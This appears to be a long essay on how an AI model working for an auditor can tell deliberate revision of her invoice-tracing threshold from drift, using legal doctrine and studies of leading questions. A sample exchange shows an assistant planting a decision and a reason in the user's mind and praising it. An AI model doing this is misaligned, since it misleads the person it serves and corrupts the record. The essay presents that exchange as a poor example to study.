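
### Whether the reason ever costs her anything

The auditor saves time on small invoices in every version of the story, so the time saved isn't evidence for one version over another. But if her stated reason is the real one, it should have other consequences, some of them inconvenient. If she stopped tracing small invoices to concentrate on large contracts, the log should show more hours on large contracts. If the error data showed that invoices from new suppliers go wrong at any size, she should trace a 3,000-euro invoice from a new supplier, even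 in filing week.

An auditor doing more work where the error data justify it is useful evidence of deliberate revision, because tiredness would lead her to do less. A deadline would make her want to do less of everything, whereas the error data would justify doing less in one place and more in another. If she follows her stated reason only when it lets her stop early, she is behaving as she would if the deadline were her only reason.

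But people also fail to act on reasons they really have. The prescribers who promised to monitor a patient but didn't order the test in time may have forgotten. The auditor could have raised her threshold because of the data and then, through weakness of will, neglected the extra work on contracts. Some good reasons involve no extra work. If a client installs software that matches every invoice to an order and a delivery note, tracing the small ones by hand may be pointless, and nothing else needs more attention. Extra work isn't proof either, because an auditor who feels guilty about skipping invoices may work harder on contracts to make up for it.

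### Whether it explains how far and when

If the error data caused the change, they should help explain why she chose a threshold of 20,000 euros rather than 10,000 or 50,000. Suppose they show almost no serious problems below 12,000 but quite a few between 12,000 and 20,000. Her reason then supports a threshold of 12,000. Something else must have led her to set it at 20,000, perhaps a deadline or a misreading of the figures.

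Dates can be equally strong evidence. If she finished her review on 10 March and wrote her first plan at 20,000 on 14 March, the data are a plausible cause of the change. But if her threshold had already reached 15,000 by January, the data can explain only the last part of the rise.

Still, a stated reason can be real even if it fits the change only loosely. Experts round their figures, and phasing in a policy client by client spreads one decision over many months. A change made in filing week may also have a reason other than the deadline. The pressure may have led her to open the error data, but she may have been prepared to keep tracing small invoices if the data had shown they were risky. In that case the deadline affected when she looked into the question, but she based her decision on the data.

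A close fit can also mislead if the auditor gave her reason after seeing the log. She would know when and how far her threshold had moved, and could unknowingly choose an explanation to match.

These kinds of evidence overlap, so they shouldn't be scored separately and multiplied. A dated note that cites the error data shows that she knew of the change, that she had the reason at the time and often that the timing fits, so treating these as independent would count one note three times. Her later conduct adds more, because writing a note in March doesn't make it any easier to trace a new supplier's invoice late on a filing night.

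### Good judgement without a stated reason

These tests favour people who can say why they do things, but much expertise doesn't include that ability. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of recognising a face without being able to say how.

An auditor who has traced small invoices for twenty years may notice that they no longer seem suspicious to her, and raise her threshold from 5,000. When the assistant asks why, she says that you get a feel for it. She may be responding to details she has never put into words, such as how a supplier numbers its invoices or how quickly the delivery notes arrive. If those details do tend to accompany honest invoices, she has a reason that bears on the work. If she would also have kept the threshold at 5,000 had the invoices still seemed suspicious, the change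 was deliberate, because a deliberate revision requires a reason but not the ability to state it.

The same learning could also have changed her practice without her noticing. That change wouldn't be erosion, because a reason bearing on the work shaped it, but it wouldn't be deliberate revision either, because she never adopted it. The table of probabilities above leaves out this case. She would very probably say yes if the assistant asked, so counting her case among the changes that were not deliberate would make a yes a little less informative still.

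An assistant that relied on written reasons would treat tacit experts unfairly. Suppose that for them the probability of a note is only 0.10 after a deliberate revision and 0.01 otherwise. Finding no note would then reduce the probability of deliberate revision after a yes from 54% to 52%, compared with 43% under the earlier figures. The assistant would need to know roughly how often a particular expert writes things down before it could conclude anything from a missing note.

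We can learn more from her conduct. If she has learned to recognise risky invoices, she should still check an odd-looking one below 20,000 euros now and then, and those should turn out to be false more often than invoices drawn at random from the same range. If she is merely tired, what she skips should depend more on the time of day than on the invoice. A colleague could also give her a set of old invoices, some of them known to be false, and see whether she picks those out better than chance. Success would show that she has the skill, but not that her threshold rose because of it, since a skilled auditor can also be tired.

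In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the person has practiced for a long time with good feedback. The auditor gets feedback only on the invoices she traces, so her feeling that small invoices are safe deserves more trust if she formed it before her threshold rose than if she formed it afterwards. The assistant can't tell from the log when the feeling began, but the auditor may have mentioned it to someone at the time.

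Pressing a skilled auditor for a reason could make her account less reliable, because people readily supply a reason and then come to believe it. An honest "I can't say" may be better evidence than a fluent account of error rates she has never looked up.

### Courts and agencies that change course

American courts have long judged whether an explanation for a change of practice is good enough. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, they can set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and the Supreme Court has set out what an agency must say when it abandons an earlier position.

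In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court reviewed a change in the Federal Communications Commission's policy on swearing on television. For about 25 years, the commission had normally tolerated a single, fleeting expletive. It dropped that exception in 2004 and then found two live awards shows indecent. The Court upheld the decision, saying that an agency must ordinarily show that it knows it is changing position and must have good reasons for the new policy. It doesn't have to show that these are better than the reasons for the old one. It has to say more if the new policy rests on findings of fact that contradict the earlier ones, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

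The purpose is to stop an agency from quietly ignoring rules that are still in force, while leaving the choice of policy to the agency. The requirement of awareness would catch unnoticed drift. But the Court also said that a "conscious change of course" is adequate evidence that the agency believes its new policy to be better. That is a fair assumption about a commission that debates and publishes an order. It would be wrong about an akratic auditor, who consciously stops at 20,000 while believing that 5,000 is better.

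Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for four dissenting justices, thought the majority required too little of agencies. He argued that an agency must also answer the question "Why did you change?", and that it can't do so just by giving reasons for liking the new policy. He imagined an official who tosses a coin to decide which side of the road people should drive on. The coin toss explains the first choice, since either side would do, but it doesn't explain switching sides 25 years later. The Commission had originally tolerated fleeting expletives to stay clear of First Amendment limits, and Breyer found that it used 28 words to explain its change of mind on that point.

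Breyer's question suits the assistant's purpose better than the majority's does. The auditor can give good reasons for a threshold of 20,000 whether or not they led her to adopt it. To explain why she changed it, she has to name something that happened, such as a review or a new client, and the assistant can look for signs of that event. Answering also involves considering why she had the old standard, as Holton's criteria for breaking a resolution do. Breyer accepted that sometimes the only answer will be that the agency now weighs the same considerations differently, and an expert whose knowledge is tacit may have no better answer.

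In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), a unanimous Supreme Court said that judges must first decide whether an agency changed an existing policy at all. If it did, they ask whether it showed awareness of the change, offered good reasons and took account of serious reliance on the old policy. The Food and Drug Administration had refused to let two companies sell flavoured liquids for e-cigarettes, and the companies complained that its guidance had led them to expect a more lenient test. On scientific evidence, comparisons between products and types of device, the Court found the refusals consistent enough with the guidance, which had never laid down a clear test.

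The doctrine rests on the idea that an agency should not mislead the people it regulates. But an agency can partly escape it by being vague, because it is hard for an agency to depart from a position it never clearly took. The Court conceded that companies may have come away expecting a less demanding standard.

An assistant should begin with the same question. It inferred the auditor's 5,000 threshold from her conduct, and she may never have had such a standard. Perhaps she was working mainly for small firms at the time and has always adjusted the figure to the client. If so, she never gave up a 5,000 threshold, but some people asked why they had done so would give an explanation anyway.

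### Reasons that arrive too late

Courts are stricter about the timing of an agency's reasons than about their quality. This rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganise the company. The Commission found they had acted honestly and paid a fair price, but still made them surrender the shares at cost plus 4% interest. The Commission said it was applying principles courts had already established for people in positions of trust.

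The Court held that those principles didn't forbid the purchases. The Commission then defended its order by citing its long experience of reorganisations and the power that managers have over them. The Court refused to consider whether that reason would have been good enough, because it would judge the order only on the grounds on which the Commission had acted. Congress had given this kind of policy judgement to the Commission, and a court that upheld the order on some other ground would be making the judgement itself. The Supreme Court (1943) added that it wasn't asking the Commission to justify itself in any particular style.

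The dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1947, in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.*, after the Commission had reached the same result with a new rationale, and this time the Commission won. Critics can cite this outcome to argue that sending a decision back wastes everyone's time if the agency can keep it by issuing it again with better reasons.

The Government raised this objection in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of Univ. of Cal.* (2020), a Supreme Court case about DACA, a programme that let some 700,000 immigrants who had arrived as children stay temporarily and work. In September 2017, Acting Secretary Elaine Duke ended the programme on the sole ground that it was illegal. After a court found her explanation inadequate, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, issued a second memorandum defending the decision. It repeated that the programme was illegal but added that its legality was at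 least doubtful and that there were policy reasons to end it.

The majority refused to consider the added reasons. An agency in this position can explain its original reasons more fully, or it can make a new decision and give any reasons for it. Nielsen had chosen to defend the old decision, so she could rely only on the reasons Duke had given. The majority said this rule lets the public respond to the agency's actual reasons, gives people confidence that those reasons aren't just convenient positions for a lawsuit, and spares courts from reviewing reasons that keep changing. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued that the rule restricts what an agency's lawyers may say in court, not what its officials may say. The majority answered that the problem was when the reasons were given, regardless of who gave them.

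Duke's own reason had another fault: it covered only part of what she changed. The finding of illegality concerned the programme's benefits, such as permission to work. It didn't cover the decision to hold off deporting people, yet Duke ended both. The Court compared this with an earlier case in which regulators had required cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. They came to doubt the seatbelts and scrapped the whole requirement, although they had found nothing against airbags. An auditor whose data support a threshold of 12,000 but who moves to 20,000 has likewise justified only part of the change.

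The rule against late reasons determines which reasons can support an agency's decision in court, not why the agency acted. Even if Duke had all of Nielsen's policy reasons in mind in 2017, the Court would have disregarded them because she hadn't given them. A reason given on time may also not be the real one. Lawfare compares the DACA ruling with a case from the year before, in which Chief Justice John Roberts found that the Trump administration's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census was a pretext. The auditor's dated note could also be a pretext, which is why the stipulated probability of finding such a note after erosion was low but not zero.

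The e-cigarette case raised the related problem of whether an omission matters if correcting it would not have changed the decision. The FDA had told companies that their marketing plans would be critical, but then didn't evaluate them "for the sake of efficiency". It later argued that the omission was harmless because it had read similar plans from other companies and refused them too. The Court didn't decide whether the omission was harmless. It acknowledged that commentators had long puzzled over how to reconcile the rule against new grounds with the principle that harmless errors don't matter, and it sent the question back to the lower court.

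An auditor could make the FDA's argument. She raised her threshold to 20,000 without looking at the error data, but she has now looked, and they support that figure. This is a good argument for keeping the threshold, but it doesn't explain how the threshold rose, because she hadn't yet seen the data.

### What an expert owes an assistant

The case for the legal rule depends on things that are true of agencies and not of the auditor, so it doesn't show that experts should keep the records that agencies keep, or that an assistant should disregard any reason they didn't write down in time. An agency exercises power that Congress gave it over people who can't opt out. Breyer noted that the members of the Communications Commission don't answer directly to voters, which in his view makes it all the more important that they give reasons a court can review. A company that the FDA turns down needs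 to know the grounds to contest them.

The demand is unusual even within government. An appeals court will uphold a lower court's correct decision even if the judge gave the wrong reason for it. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, a *Yale Law Journal* article, points out that judges also uphold laws on grounds that Congress never mentioned. It argues that distrust of agency lawyers alone does not explain why agencies get stricter treatment.

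The assistant works for the auditor, so she does not have to justify her power over it to the assistant, and it has no authority to overturn her decisions. Her firm, her clients and the profession's regulators may well be entitled to an explanation of her threshold, and the audit file may have to include one for them. The assistant can read that file if she lets it, but it is not entitled to an explanation just because the file exists.

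The legal rule also wouldn't help the assistant find out what happened. A court that finds no timely reason sets the decision aside. If the assistant did the same and went back to 5,000 whenever it found no note, it would override many auditors who had changed for good reasons, since on the stipulated figures 60% of deliberate revisers leave no note. It would also override nearly every expert whose reasons are tacit. The assistant should treat a missing note only as evidence. If the auditor says yes but left no note, there is a 43% chance that she made the change deliberately.

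## Whether and how an assistant should ask

An auditor's endorsement of her higher threshold is weak evidence of how it rose, so an assistant might do better not to ask. It could follow her latest behaviour, keep to the old standard, or infer which of the two she wants.

An assistant that follows the auditor's latest behaviour copies erosion as readily as improvement, and its drafts can then speed up the erosion. One safeguard is to wait until a new pattern repeats. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this when inferring preferences from more than a million recorded actions on social media. Someone who scrolls past a post may dislike it or may just be busy, so a single skip doesn't count. An explicit action that supports a preference, such as a like, adds one point, and an implicit one adds half a point. A long-term preference needs 20 points, or 50 if the evidence is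 implicit. With a rule like this, one bad night wouldn't change the auditor's threshold in the learned model. But forty deadline evenings are also a repeated pattern, and repetition shows only that a practice has lasted.

Keeping the old standard while the assistant is unsure protects the people who rely on the audit. But if the auditor moved to 20,000 euros because of her error data, the assistant would be overruling her without saying so, and she would have to strike the same invoices out of every draft.

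Inferring a change without asking is hard, even when the assistant needs to know only the person's new preference. In *HorizonBench*, simulated users mention a life event, such as a promotion, but not the preference it changed. A model must then choose which of five replies suits the user now. The best of 25 models was right 52.8% of the time. The researchers also gave two newer models only the relevant conversations for 200 of the questions. GPT-6 Astra got 27% right and Gemini 4 Argon got 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised those scores by 22 and 11 points.

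The researchers chose hard questions, keeping only those that five models had got wrong without the history. People did better on a related task, in which three annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event. Most of them picked the intended new preference in 86.7% of 60 cases. But even perfect inference of preferences would show only that the auditor now likes to stop at 20,000, but not why.

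### Why ask at all

The auditor may know things that aren't in the log. A client may have phoned about new purchasing software, or a partner may have told her in conversation to spend less time on small items. She also has authority over the plan, within her firm's rules, and an assistant that picks a threshold by inference makes part of her decision for her. Asking is also more respectful than quietly correcting for what the assistant takes to be her lapses, because it lets her object that the log is wrong or that the old figure was never her standard.

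Much of the case for asking holds even if the expert's memory is poor, because she can decide what to do next without knowing how her practice changed. The objections are that questions interrupt her, that their wording may change what she thinks, and that she may say yes just to stop the questions.

### When people want a question

Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, give some idea of when an interruption is welcome. They call a preference established if the user has stated it and nothing contradicts it, uncertain if the evidence is ambiguous, and revised if newer evidence has superseded it. For each of 500 dialogues in five languages, three annotators chose between replies that followed different strategies.

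| Strategy that annotators preferred | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the known preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Ask for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Check whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offer options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Update to the new preference | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

Almost nobody wanted the assistant to ask about a settled preference. When the preference was uncertain, 55.4% of choices were for asking or checking. Even after a revision, 44.6% were, compared with 26.2% for simply updating. The objection that questions interrupt people is therefore strong against an assistant that asks about everything, but much weaker against one that asks about a change.

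Current models don't reliably make this distinction. Dey and colleagues let eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, reply freely. They counted a reply as acceptable if its main strategy was one of those annotators favoured. The models chose an acceptable strategy in 83.1% of replies when the preference was established, 36.9% when it was uncertain and 47.9% when it was revised. Most often they kept acting on the old preference.

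The models could recognise a better reply, though. When they had to pick from four replies, two of them acceptable, they succeeded more than 80% of the time in every state. When the researchers told them which strategy to use, they followed it in 95% of turns. General instructions and worked examples in the prompt helped much less. Examples raised the share of acceptable replies by 4.7 points for revised preferences but lowered it by 3.4 points for established ones. A designer might therefore use a separate rule to decide when to ask and leave only the wording to the model.

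These results apply only partly to professional standards. Language models played 250 invented users with tastes in things like restaurants, hotels and music. Someone who used to prefer savoury food and now enjoys cake is the only authority on that change, and usually has no standard to fall short of. The "revised" category also covers any preference that newer evidence has overtaken, so it could include both the auditor who reviewed her data and the one who drifted. And the annotators chose the reply they liked best, which may not be the one that draws out an accurate answer, since a busy auditor might prefer a single yes button.

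### Questions that shape their answers

The choice-blindness experiments found that defending an answer can move people towards it. Recent work on language models suggests that the assistant's wording can contribute to this shift.

*Science Advances* published one such study in March 2026. An earlier abstract, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, describes two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI system suggested biased ways to finish their sentences. Their opinions moved towards the system's position, both in what they wrote and in a survey afterwards. The topics included the death penalty and votes for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Scientific American reports that participants mostly did not notice the bias or the change in their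 own views, and that warning them before or after made no difference. The suggestions also changed people's views more than ready-made arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. Suggesting a reason to the auditor and adding that she can ignore it would therefore be a poor remedy.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) helps explain how this can happen to someone who is thinking honestly. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the AI system showed them. If the assistant asks, "Is it because small invoices rarely contain errors?", the auditor may agree with the claim and accept it as her reason, even if it never influenced what she did. The system in that study was built to push an opinion, and a neutral one may have less effect, but an assistant that suggests a reason is no longer neutral about that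 reason.

A question can also plant a false memory. In an illustrative example from *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), a witness sees a crime involving a knife, an AI interviewer asks about a gun, and the witness comes to remember a gun. "What did your error review in March find?" is the same kind of question if there was no review.

An expert may also agree with a statement because agreeing is easier than objecting. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI replies and justify the choice. On some trials, the page showed the reply they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." They missed 91% of the 200 switches. Some of their justifications still matched the reply they had chosen, so not everyone had lost track of it, but they didn't object. An auditor knows her own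 plans far better than these people knew strangers' texts. Even so, she might let "You decided in March" pass if correcting it would take longer than agreeing.

Making it take more effort to agree can help. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students received AI suggestions for their writing, some of them flawed. When students only had to select suggestions, 30.8% of responses showed blanket acceptance, compared with 15.6% when they also had to justify their choices in writing. The students who wrote justifications mainly rejected more of the flawed suggestions. But the auditor has no flawed suggestion to catch, and asking her to justify 20,000 encourages her to argue for it. Recounting what happened also takes effort, but it doesn't give her anything to defend.

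The assistant should also keep the auditor's account in her own words. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote about politics with and without AI help. They came across as more opinionated with help. Many objected to such distortions, yet they preferred the assisted text even when they knew about the distortions. If the assistant turned "it was a busy spring, I suppose" into "a risk-based reallocation of audit effort", the auditor might well prefer the second version and sign it.

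### A method built on reflection

Some designers want the dialogue to change people's minds. The system in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* helps people work out what they mean by a value, such as respectful behaviour by a software agent that gathers apples on a grid. It sorts examples of the agent's behaviour into groups and shows the person one from each to comment on. A language model then suggests which features the person seems to rely on and which others they might consider, and the person says whether those matter. If this changes their view, they comment on the examples again.

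Next, the system looks for the example it is least sure about. For a piece of behaviour τ, its uncertainty is

U(τ) = 1 − |p(respectful | τ) − p(disrespectful | τ)|

The measure of uncertainty about an example reaches its maximum of 1 when the model assigns the two labels equal probability. The person judges that example and explains why, and the model uses the whole conversation to predict their later judgements.

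With 21 participants, the predictions were right 68% of the time, against 59% for a version without the reflective exchange. This score gives respectful and disrespectful cases equal weight. With nine participants who judged dilemmas for a self-driving car, the predictions were right 65% of the time with the exchange and 53% without it. A small network trained on 30 labelled cases from each person did better than dialogue on the car dilemmas, at 79%, but worse on respect, at 59%.

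Participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue, so the scores measure how well the system captured the views they held by then. Several had changed their definition of respect because of features the system proposed. The paper presents this as a benefit, which is fair if the aim is to help someone form a view, but it is a drawback if the aim is to learn how an existing practice arose. The assistant could use the same search for borderline examples, showing the auditor the invoices it is least sure she would trace. It should not share its theories about her reasons until she has given her own account.

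### An order of questioning

*SparkMe*, a 2026 paper on AI interviewers, defines a leading question as one that introduces new content, embeds presuppositions or evaluates the person's response. This definition is a useful test for each question. By that test, "Do you endorse this improvement?" is leading, and so is saying "That makes sense" after an answer.

The assistant should first describe the change neutrally and give examples. "The plans started at 5,000 last spring and start at 20,000 now" is accurate whether or not the change was deliberate, while "you raised your threshold" implies a decision. The examples should include evenings when she traced smaller invoices, because showing only the ones she skipped would make the change look more settled than it is. Seeing real plans also lets her dispute the description before anyone relies on it.

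Next, the assistant should ask the auditor whether she had noticed the change. It should ask before she explains her reasons, because afterwards she will find it awkward to say she hadn't. The assistant could get a more reliable answer by asking for her threshold before showing her the log. But a question can feel like a trap when the assistant already knows the answer, so it should say why it is asking.

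The assistant should ask what happened only after that, and before it asks for approval. Once she has said that 20,000 is right, she may remember the spring in a way that supports her answer. A question about events also yields details to check, such as a date or a client's name. The interviewer in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) asks for concrete stories instead of self-ratings, and quotes people's own words when it follows up. Both methods would work well with the auditor. According to the paper's subtitle, though, interviews elicit "traits, not decision policies", so what she says about her thoroughness can't replace the log as a guide to which invoices she traces.

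The assistant should never suggest a reason for the change, whether flattering or unflattering. Asking "Was it the deadlines?" could lead a conscientious auditor to confess to a lapse that never occurred. A list of possible reasons could also lead her. But people often need a cue to remember anything, so if the assistant has found a dated note, it can show her the note after she has tried to remember without it. She should try first because a good reason in the files is easy to adopt in hindsight. The assistant should also accept "I don't know", or she will give a better-sounding answer instead.

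If she does give a reason, the assistant should describe a case where that reason wouldn't hold, such as a run of false small invoices at a similar client. If she would still stop at 20,000, she may have another reason she hasn't mentioned, and the assistant can ask about it. Answering a hypothetical question takes little effort, so what she does in a real case deserves more weight.

Finally, the assistant should ask again some weeks later, away from any deadline. If she held the opinion only because of the pressure, she will probably have dropped it by then. Repeating the question once is enough, since a third or fourth yes would add almost no evidence. The assistant shouldn't begin by reminding her what she said before. If the matter first comes up in filing week, the assistant can ask only what she wants in tonight's plan and wait for a quieter day to ask about her standard.

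### A poor exchange and a better one

Late in filing week, an assistant writes to an auditor, "You've decided to focus on invoices above 20,000 euros, which makes sense because smaller ones rarely contain errors. Do you endorse this change?" The auditor types "yes" and returns to her plan. The assistant records the change as a deliberate revision based on error rates.

She never mentioned error rates or said that she had decided anything. The assistant suggested both the decision and the reason, praised the result, and asked her when a longer answer would have kept her at her desk. If a colleague asks about the threshold next year, she may give the assistant's reason as her own.

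In the better exchange, the assistant waits until a Tuesday in July and asks whether she has ten minutes to look at how her plans have changed. It shows her a plan from fourteen months ago that starts at 5,000 euros, a recent one that starts at 20,000, and eight invoices from the range in between, two of which she traced. It asks whether she had noticed the change. She says she hadn't and would have guessed about 10,000.

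The assistant asks what she remembers of the months when the figure was rising, and adds that it's fine if she remembers nothing. She says it was a busy spring. One client had also brought in software that matches every invoice to an order and a delivery note, so she stopped checking that client's small invoices. The assistant then tells her that each of its drafts had copied her most recent plan, whichever client that was for. She says that could be how the change spread to her other clients.

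"You said the software matches every invoice," the assistant writes. "Suppose you learned that the client's staff can switch the matching off. What would you do?" She says she would go back to 5,000 for that client. The assistant asks about the clients without such software. She reads down the list and says she can't see why any of them should be at 20,000. She tells it to start their plans at 5,000 again and to leave the client with the software where it is. The assistant saves her answers as she gave them and says it will come back to this in September.

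The apparent change was probably two changes, a deliberate revision for one client and, for the rest, unnoticed drift that the assistant had helped to spread. A yes or no to the endorsement question would have had to cover both. Her story about the software may still be a reconstruction, but the assistant can check whether the client installed it before her plans for that client changed. The conversation took ten minutes instead of two seconds, which is reasonable for a threshold that determines which invoices nobody reads but far too long for the layout of a spreadsheet.

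### What each reply permits

The auditor's instructions determine what goes into her next plan, as long as the plan stays within her firm's rules, but not what the assistant should record about the past.

| The auditor's reply | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|
| She noticed the change, gives a reason that fits the dates, and would go back if it failed | Update the learned model and record a probable deliberate revision, with the reason and what would reverse it |
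| She hadn't noticed, but wants to keep 20,000 | Apply 20,000 from now on and record that she adopted it today |
| She thinks 5,000 is right but keeps stopping at 20,000 | Keep both, one as her standard and the other as what she does under pressure |
| She gives different answers in filing week and in July | Keep both until she settles the matter |
| She trusts 20,000 but can't say why | Use it provisionally and suggest a check of results or a colleague's view |
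| She says that nothing has changed and each case was an exception | Show her how many exceptions there were and ask which of them she would make a rule |
| She would rather not discuss it | Follow her instructions for each plan and draw no conclusion about her standard |

Recording how a threshold arose helps the assistant with new clients, even if the next draft for the current client will start at 20,000 either way. If she raised the threshold because software now matches the invoices, the assistant knows to draft from 20,000 for another client with such software and from 5,000 for one without. If the threshold drifted up, the assistant has no such basis for choosing, even if she has since adopted it. The assistant can also use the recorded reason to decide when to raise the subject again, for example when the client replaces its software.

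Keeping both standards can be practical as well as honest. If an auditor believes in the 5,000 threshold but gives in on deadline evenings, the assistant can draft the full list and put the invoices below 20,000 at the end, so that she can see what she is leaving out if she stops early. The assistant can also ask her in July whether she would like a reminder in March.

To check results, she could trace a random sample of the invoices she now skips. If 5% of them were false, the chance that a sample of 59 would include no false one is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So if all 59 are genuine, she has fairly good evidence that the rate is below 5%, assuming that tracing exposes a false invoice. For equally good evidence that the rate is below 1%, she would need to trace 299 and find all of them genuine. If she decides that is too many, she will at least know how limited the evidence from a smaller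 sample is. Asking a colleague takes less work, and the colleague's view is more independent if they propose a threshold for the client before seeing hers.

### When someone else bears the cost

If the auditor misses a false invoice for 12,000 euros, the loss may fall on the lenders and investors who rely on the accounts. Her yes can show that she accepts the risk, but she can't accept it on their behalf. This limits the argument from her authority over her own work. It is also another reason not to apply results about restaurant preferences here, because in those cases the person who answers also eats the meal.

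The client's consent isn't enough. A company may be glad of a cheaper audit with fewer questions, and its managers may be the people the audit is supposed to check. The auditor can't poll future investors either, so her firm and her profession's rules and regulators have to stand in for them. A threshold outside the firm's policy therefore needs approval from whoever the policy names, however sincerely she endorses it.

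Patients can often say what they want. A doctor who has come to order fewer follow-up tests may be sparing people trouble they don't want, and some patients would agree if she asked them, but others would want the tests. Her endorsement shows how she would like to practise, but the patient should have a say in which risks to take. Likewise, a therapist who no longer starts trauma work should find out what the patient wants before assuming the patient shares her reluctance.

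Whether to ask also depends on the direction of the change. If the auditor lowers her threshold for tracing invoices to 2,000 euros, she spends more of her own time and perhaps the client's money, and her endorsement may be enough. If the change saves her time and moves risk onto others, the assistant has more reason to suggest a check before copying the change to more clients.

If the assistant reported every such change to a partner, an auditor would have a strong motive to say hers was deliberate and give a respectable reason, and the assistant would learn less from her. It is better to keep what she says about the past between her and the assistant, and to leave the threshold visible in the audit file, where her reviewers can question it. The firm can set a rule in advance about which changes need a second opinion, and tell its staff. The assistant can then remind her that a plan needs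 approval, and refuse to help her disguise the threshold, without passing on her remark about the busy spring. Where a change could seriously hurt someone soon, as when a prescriber stops ordering a safety test, such a rule may require the assistant to alert a colleague at once. The prescriber should know about the rule before she answers the first question.
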